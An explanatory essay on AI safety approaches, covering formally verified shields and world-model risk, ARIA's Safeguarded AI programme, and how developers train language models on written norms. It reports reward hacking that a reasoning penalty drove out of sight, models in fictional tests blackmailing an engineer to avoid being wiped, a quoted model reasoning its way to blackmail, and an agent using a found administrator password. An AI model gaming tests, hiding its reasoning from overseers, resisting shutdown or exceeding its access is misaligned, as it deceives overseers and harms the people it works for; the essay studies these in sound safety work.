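*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* counts only verifiers at level 8 or above as strong enough. At level 8, the tests cover a known share of the possibilities in a finite time. At level 9, the verifier proves an upper limit on the probability of failure. As with Lean, a formal proof at level 9 is sufficient even if nobody can read it. A system can also mix levels, using a strict model of its sensors and a looser one of the people it meets.

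A written world model also helps with oversight. A regulator who thinks one of its assumptions is wrong can point to it and demand a change, which is impossible when the assumptions are implicit in a network's training data.

### A shield for a water tank

A small version of this scheme already works. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues attach a program called a shield to a system that learns by trial and reward. The shield blocks any action that could lead to a forbidden state, during and after training.

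The main example is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. A learning program opens and closes the inflow valve to try to save energy, but it isn't given the relationship between the water level and the heater's consumption. The specification requires that the tank never overflow or run dry, and that the valve stay in each new position for at least three seconds to limit wear. The hand-built world model includes only the flow rates: 1 to 2 litres per second in when the valve is open, nothing in when it is closed, and 0 to 1 litre per second out.

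Software then treats the problem as a game against an opponent who may choose any flows that the model allows. It marks every state that breaks the specification, then every state from which the opponent could force the tank into a marked one, and so on until there are no more to mark. This game has 602 states. The shield permits an action only if every possible result is unmarked. In whole litres, with 1 to 99 as the safe range, that gives two limits:

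opening the valve: level + 3 × 2 ≤ 99, so level ≤ 93
closing the valve: level − 3 × 1 ≥ 1, so level ≥ 4

The shield therefore has to act well before anything goes wrong. An alarm at 99 litres would not help if the valve had opened a second earlier and had to stay open for two more seconds.

A shield can either give the learning program a list of safe actions or replace an unsafe choice with a safe one. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield enforces the specification and forbids no more than the world model requires. The computation needed to build the shield depends on the specification and the simplified model, not on the learning program, so developers can keep the same shield when they switch to a larger program. But they cannot remove it once training ends, because a program whose unsafe choices were corrected may never have learned to avoid them.

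*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests shields that limit the probability of disaster. In one small grid world, an agent has to cross slippery ground to reach a goal without touching lava. In another, it has to avoid an adversary. Before training, software calculates the lowest achievable probability of disaster, assuming in the second world that the adversary plays as well as possible. The researchers trained agents with several risk thresholds and without a shield, and averaged five runs of each. They conclude that shielding against a worst-case adversary frees the agent to learn its task because it no longer has to learn by trial and error how to avoid being caught.

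The toolkit generates its world model automatically from the simulated environment, so the two should match. Nobody can generate a model this way for a real kitchen or power grid. Researchers are trying to move beyond simple environments, and *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites methods for agents that see only part of their surroundings, groups of agents, continuous environments and unknown dynamics. When the dynamics are unknown, software has to estimate the world model from data, which brings back the problem of unfamiliar situations.

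### How a wrong model changes the risk

The water tank's guarantee holds only if the model is right. If the inflow could actually reach 3 litres per second, the shield would still let the valve open at 93 litres, and three seconds later the tank could contain 102. Alshiekh and colleagues built this limit into the game by counting any observation that contradicts the model as a win for the controller.

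The same problem affects guarantees stated as probabilities. Suppose a verifier proves that the chance of harm is one in a million if the world model is right. There is a 1% chance that the model is wrong, and in that case the chance of harm is 10%. The total risk is

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.001

This is about one in a thousand, or a thousand times the proven figure. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so a better proof would hardly reduce it.

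| Change | Total risk |
|---|---|
| None | about 1 in 1,000 |
| The proof gives one in a billion instead of one in a million | about 1 in 1,000 |
| The chance of a wrong model falls from 1% to 0.1% | about 1 in 10,000 |
| A monitor prevents nine in ten of the harms from a wrong model | about 1 in 10,000 |

Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proven safe for n steps is actually safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in 10,000, the guarantee is about 90% for 1,000 steps but only 37% for 10,000. These are minimums, since a wrong model does not always lead to harm. The decline is one reason to approve a system for a limited period and then verify it again, as they suggest.

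They also recommend watching for observations that contradict the world model and switching to a backup when one appears. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the paper was drafted, thinks such monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. He made the objection in the discussion under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach by Nora Ammann, another co-author. His complaint about the word "guaranteed" is fair, but the calculation shows that a proof that depends on a model needs monitoring.

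Other critics accuse advocates of promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe, a researcher in formal verification, replies that the specification can include a probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues add that the verifier can account for uncertainty about the model, and would then output one in a thousand in this example. That figure is less misleading, but someone still has to supply the 1%. No proof can establish that number, because it is an estimate of how likely the model's builders are to have overlooked something.

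### ARIA's change of plan

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme based on these ideas. It began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and is due to end in late 2027. The original plan, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*, was for one organization to receive £18 million to develop the machine learning for a "gatekeeper" AI, and for other teams to apply it to energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. Nine teams were preparing applications by April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

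ARIA cancelled the £18 million project in late 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought general models would soon have many of the skills the project was meant to develop. ARIA later also dropped the second round of funding for applications but let the existing projects finish. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the assumption that high-risk AI might not be made openly available.

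In May 2026 the programme's new director, Nora Ammann, published a revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*, which moves the £18 million to an open-source toolkit that lets AI agents write models and proofs and lets people check them. The programme had also aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers. Ammann writes that timely international agreement on this has become less likely, so the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient.

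ARIA is starting with cybersecurity, where the world model mostly has to describe software. An earlier American military programme, HACMS, showed that verified software could withstand sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. The method scaled poorly because writing the proofs took so much work, and ARIA hopes AI will change that. It is providing £22 million for eight projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

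The programme has so far demonstrated little of what it was set up to show, and in Ammann's plan the demonstrations are still to come. The application team that ARIA features on its website has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes and identified promising uses. This work is useful preparation, but it does not test whether a gatekeeper can keep a powerful AI system safe.

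### Modelling people and biology

The most serious objection is that nobody can write an adequate model of the things that matter most. A commenter on Ammann's defence, whose doctoral work was on generating programs automatically, asked how anyone would model human psychology well enough to prove that an AI system will not exploit it.

Ammann replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is correct whether the temperature is 20 or 45. The rule for following distances in self-driving cars works this way, since it allows for any braking by the car ahead up to a set maximum. To model human behaviour, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a set of possible behaviours, without estimating how likely each one is, and having a verifier check them all.

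Such caution can rule out every action a system could take. If the water tank's model included inflows of up to 40 litres per second, opening the valve for three seconds could add 120 litres to a 100-litre tank. The valve could never safely open, but the tank could run dry if it stayed shut, so no shield would exist. Similarly, a model that included every possible reaction to a message would stop a chatbot from sending any. The reply therefore works for a robot that must keep its distance from people, but not for a system whose job is to talk to them.

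Another reply is to restrict the domain. Steve Omohundro, also a co-author, gives the example of machines that synthesize DNA. Proving that a new sequence is harmless would require a model of human biology that nobody has. He proposes that a biosafety board draw up a list of permitted sequences, and that the machine make nothing else. The verifier then only has to compare sequences, although engineers must also protect the machine against physical tampering. This guarantee is much more practical, but it leaves the biological judgement to the board, and a researcher with a harmless new sequence has to wait for approval.

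Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI systems can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument is less convincing, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, whereas a safety proof has to cover everything the system might do. People may also be unable to read the AI system's own model of the world.

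### Incomplete specifications and cost

A perfect world model would not help if the specification left out something important. "Harm" has no agreed mathematical definition, and a measurable substitute may stop tracking harm once a powerful system optimizes against that substitute. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a specification may have to be very accurate to withstand such optimization. Letting a neural network supply the difficult concepts, as at level 4, would bring back the problem of the car whose "red light" output also stood for pedestrians.

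They recommend starting with properties that are easy to state, such as that nobody can log in to a computer without the right credentials. It can also be easier to specify the behaviour of a whole system than of its parts. An engineer can define a collision between cars, for example, but not what makes a group of pixels a pedestrian. AI systems can help by criticizing a draft specification or finding cases in which two drafts conflict, but someone still has to decide which draft is right.

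Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates discuss narrow, well-understood domains when defending the method's feasibility, but all advanced AI when arguing for its importance. Ammann does not claim that the approach solves every risk from AI, and defends it as one investment among several. That answers the charge of overpromising, but it also means that a proof about a firewall or DNA synthesizer provides little evidence about the safety of a general-purpose assistant.

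The last objection is cost, since a developer who has to model the world and prove every action safe may lose to one who doesn't. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most of the cost comes only once, because specifications and verification methods can be reused, and that AI can do much of the work. The machine-checked proofs of 2026 support their point about AI. Ammann expects human effort to shift to checking specifications and assumptions.

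Even if proofs become easier to produce, a gatekeeper still forbids everything that nobody can prove safe. The commenter who asked about psychology also asked what fraction of economically valuable work AI could still do if it were limited to tasks that people can formally verify. The smaller that fraction is, the more a company gives up by using a gatekeeper when its competitors do not.

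## Language models: written rules, penalties and reasons

A proof of safety needs a mathematical specification, and nobody has one for most of what people want from an AI assistant, such as honesty or tact. Companies that build language models therefore describe these norms in ordinary prose and train their models to follow them.

### From a written principle to a trained model

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a vast collection of text. Its abilities come mostly from scaling up this training and the later practice on tasks. The text contains threats and lies as well as good advice, so developers have to add norms separately.

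They usually start with a written document of principles. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec. People, or AI models working from the document, write example conversations, and training makes the answers in them more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more frequent. A developer who wants to discourage some behaviour can have the grader deduct points for it:

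reward = task score − λ × (violations the grader detects)

This penalty works like the one in a physics-informed network, and λ again sets how much a violation counts. All these methods change how likely an answer is but don't make any answer impossible, so the norms are soft constraints. The penalty also applies only to violations the grader detects, just as the physics-informed network was penalized for violating the equation only at the sampled points.

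### Google's penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to see how the model reached its answer. Suppose a model has to make a faulty program pass a set of tests. It can fix the fault, or it can add code that recognizes the tests and returns the expected results. Researchers call the second solution reward hacking, and models often write in their reasoning that they are doing it.

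*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally penalized the model's written reasoning for shortcuts. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026).

| Measure | Change over the training run |
|---|---|
| Frequency of hacking-related wording | fell by 61% |
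| Features of the solutions that are typical of reward hacking | rose by 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the model did not mention | rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The 61% is a fall in how often certain words appeared, not in the number of hacks that the model openly discussed. At the start, the model mentioned 88.8 of every 100 hacks. If that number had fallen by 61%, about 35 would have remained. The model mentioned 63.6% of its hacks at the end, so the total would have fallen from 100 to about 54. But its solutions showed more signs of hacking than before.

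If hacks rose by 26%, in line with the features of the solutions, the 100 hacks would have become 126. The model would have mentioned 80 of them, only a tenth fewer than before, and failed to mention 46, four times as many as before. This estimate is rough because the features are only an indirect sign of hacking.

An example with invented numbers shows why a penalty on the reasoning can have this effect. A solution that passes the tests earns 1 point. An honest repair passes 60% of the time, and the shortcut always passes. The grader deducts half a point if the reasoning mentions a shortcut.

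| What the model does | Average reward without the penalty | Average reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts an honest repair | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Takes the shortcut and mentions it | 1 | 0.5 |
| Takes the shortcut without mentioning it | 1 | 1 |

Training favours the behaviour with the highest reward, which is now the silent shortcut. This can happen without the model intending to hide anything. Raising the penalty does not help, because it lowers only the reward in the middle row. The developer has to lower the reward for the shortcut itself, for example by adding hidden tests that it passes only 30% of the time. The shortcut's reward then falls to 0.3, and the honest repair has the highest reward.

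Google also did a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change in wording. It is much weaker evidence that the penalty caused the increase in hacking, because ordinary training can also reinforce shortcuts. Both runs were separate from Google's production models, and the run with the penalty was small.

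The penalty would have misled anyone who oversaw the model by reading its reasoning, because they would have seen far fewer mentions of hacking while the solutions got worse. Dragan and Popa cite the run as an example of why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

Reward hacking may be getting rarer. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Such a finding is more convincing when testers check the solutions for cheating, because a model's statements can improve even if its solutions don't.

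### Training on refusals and training on reasons

A developer can also teach norms through examples, and the content of those examples matters. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), after models from several companies had behaved badly in fictional tests. In one test, a model working through a company's emails learns that the engineer about to wipe it is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair.

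The team measured how often Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, did something seriously wrong in three such tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. They then trained it further on different sets of text. The amounts in the table are in tokens (words or pieces of words).

| Further training | Amount of text | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
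| Refusals in scenarios like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| Refusals that include ethical reasoning, in scenarios like the tests | about 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The AI behaved correctly in every example in the second row, but training on them achieved little. For the third row, the researchers gave the model that wrote the examples extra instructions, such as to weigh its ethical uncertainty and work openly within established rules, and then deleted these instructions before training. In the resulting refusals, the AI explained why the misconduct would be wrong, whereas in many of the second-row examples it had ignored the opportunity. The results were similar when the researchers cut each set to 8,000 conversations, so the amount of text does not explain the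 difference.

The advice in the last row is the least like the tests, because the user faces the dilemma and the AI only has to talk about it. It still worked as well as 28 times as much text about scenarios resembling the tests.

Claude produced the advice by drafting an answer and then rewriting it to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution. When the researchers left out the rewriting, the rate of misconduct was 19%, hardly better than with no further training, so the subject of the conversations was not enough by itself. When they instead left out a step in which Claude improved the user's question, the rate rose only to 2%. Most of the benefit therefore came from how closely the answers followed the written principles.

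Kutasov and colleagues then used automated audits, which look for misconduct in a wider range of situations. Training on scenarios like the tests did not reduce misconduct in these audits, whereas the model trained on advice had the best overall score on an older version of them. Anthropic had also trained a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on scenarios like the tests, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on such scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect without reducing it much overall. Google's penalty similarly weakened a different warning sign.

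### Teaching the constitution as a subject

The team also trained a model on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well, before the model learned to hold conversations. An AI model wrote the stories and the documents, which were in the style of ordinary web text. The team reasoned that a model falls back on what it has read when its safety training does not cover a situation, and that many stories about AI involve machines that turn on people. Training on a large set of these documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories was about blackmail. This experiment used a different starting model and only one of the tests, so its figures can't be compared with those in the table.

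Kutasov and colleagues found that models that remembered the constitution's contents better also tended to blackmail less, which suggests that they had done more than memorize it. The benefit survived a later round of reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. The researchers do not claim that it would survive training that rewards cheating, and they do not expect their methods to prevent reward hacking in such training. They mostly used small and medium-sized models and have no systematic evidence about larger ones.

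Jack Lindsey was less hopeful in *Interpretability team priorities update*, written for Anthropic's interpretability team in December 2026. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The poor results from training on refusals fit this description, but it also covers shaping character, the remedy Kutasov and colleagues recommend.

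Their own experiments showed two signs of the same problem. In the sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if part of its training applied only to the name. Models trained on the constitution also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they think. Claude Opus 4.5 still showed this difference. Training on reasons generalized better than training on refusals in these tests, but the evidence doesn't show that it generalizes well enough to rely on.

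### OpenAI's five values

OpenAI has also moved towards explaining the purpose of its norms. In October 2026 it reorganized the Model Spec around five values: a model should be faithful to what people intend, cause as little harm as possible, be honest and open, help people decide and act for themselves, and take care in its work. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models are taking more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations their instructions do not address.

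According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI still sets limits that developers and users cannot override. Developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and the developer. OpenAI retired much of its detailed guidance on style.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz compares the two versions. He finds the strictest prohibitions unchanged and the new document similar to the old one in practice. He still sees it as a set of rules for action, unlike Anthropic's constitution, which emphasizes character. The reorganization is therefore weak evidence that developers drop safety rules as models improve. Mowshowitz does object to some of the cuts, because OpenAI treated passages about curiosity and loving humanity as matters of style. He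 also points out that users can now override the principle about controlling side effects, which previously only OpenAI could change.

The new text addresses a problem with any written norm. A model that follows instructions only literally will fail in cases the author of the instructions did not foresee, but a model that decides what someone "really" wants takes the decision away from them. OpenAI says the model should raise the issue and leave the choice to the person. For example, if a user wants to send an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret it, but should not treat that prediction as the user's decision.

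Some of the additions are specific rules. The model must not get around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden action, and it must treat the side effects of its actions as real even when the task looks like a test. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they teach a model little about hard cases.

Models do not automatically follow a norm once it is published. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese report based on Reuters, OpenAI admits that its current models do not yet fully reflect its updated Model Spec and is exploring new training methods to close the gap.

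### Microsoft's ranking

In September 2026, Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct for the models it develops itself. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, described it as a constitution of sorts for future models (Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). The draft combines both approaches by banning certain actions and promoting a "humanist" mindset (Woollacott, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, 2026).

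The most distinctive feature of Microsoft's draft code of conduct is its explicit order of priority. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules to complete it.

This ranking settles a conflict that the other documents leave partly to judgement. An agent might have to copy a company's files to a new server by morning and find that it lacks permission to read one folder. If it then finds an administrator's password in an old email, a model trained mainly to finish tasks may use the password. Under Microsoft's code, the agent has to stop and report that it could not finish. But a reward for completed tasks would encourage the model to use the password, so developers would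 have to reward a justified failure as highly as a completed task.

Nobody can yet say whether the ranking works. Microsoft had not used the draft in training when it published the document. The company intends the draft to guide development from 2027, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026).

### Which norms need reasons

Rules are easier to audit than values. If a company says that its model never gives detailed instructions for building a bomb, a tester can write 1,000 requests for such instructions and count the answers that break the rule. If none do, the model probably breaks the rule on fewer than 0.3% of such requests. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes a set of difficult prompts that the company began collecting to measure how well its models follow each principle. A value such as care is harder to score,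 because two careful testers may disagree about whether an answer shows it.

A count like this is informative only if the developer has not trained the model on similar requests. Claude Sonnet 4.5's near-zero blackmail rate was accurate but gave a false impression of how the model behaved in other situations. An outside auditor would therefore need to keep the test questions secret, or at least know what the developer had trained on.

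The argument for giving models reasons is that nobody can write a rule for every situation. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version of the spec, argues that a purely rule-based approach "seems doomed" once models become capable enough. It also warns that whoever controls the top of the chain of command, possibly an AI, could direct the whole system towards any goal. A model that understood why the rules exist might refuse to follow such instructions.

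In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI writes that benefiting humanity is its own goal, not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously. The company sees a danger in training models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good, because it would then be settling moral questions for everyone who uses them. The models would also be harder to predict, because an observer would have to know how each one weighs its principles.

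Reasoning can lead a model to the wrong action too. Kutasov and colleagues quote a model that recognized that its threat could count as blackmail, called it a grey area, and went ahead because being shut down would stop it from serving American interests. After training on ethical advice, the model considered five options and accepted the shutdown because the company's leaders had approved it. It gave reasons in both cases, so developers need to check which reasons a model has learned and whether it acts on them.

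Anthropic's experiments do not settle the dispute, because they compared reasons with examples of good behaviour alone, not with written rules. Kutasov and colleagues think teaching principles together with examples works best. A direct test would train three copies of one model, one on a list of rules, one on the same list with explanations, and one on the explanations alone, then audit all three in situations the training did not cover.

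Some rules can be enforced regardless of what a model has learned in training. If an agent must never delete customer records, its owner can deny its account permission to delete them. Explanations are most useful for norms that permission settings cannot express, such as when to warn a user about an angry email.
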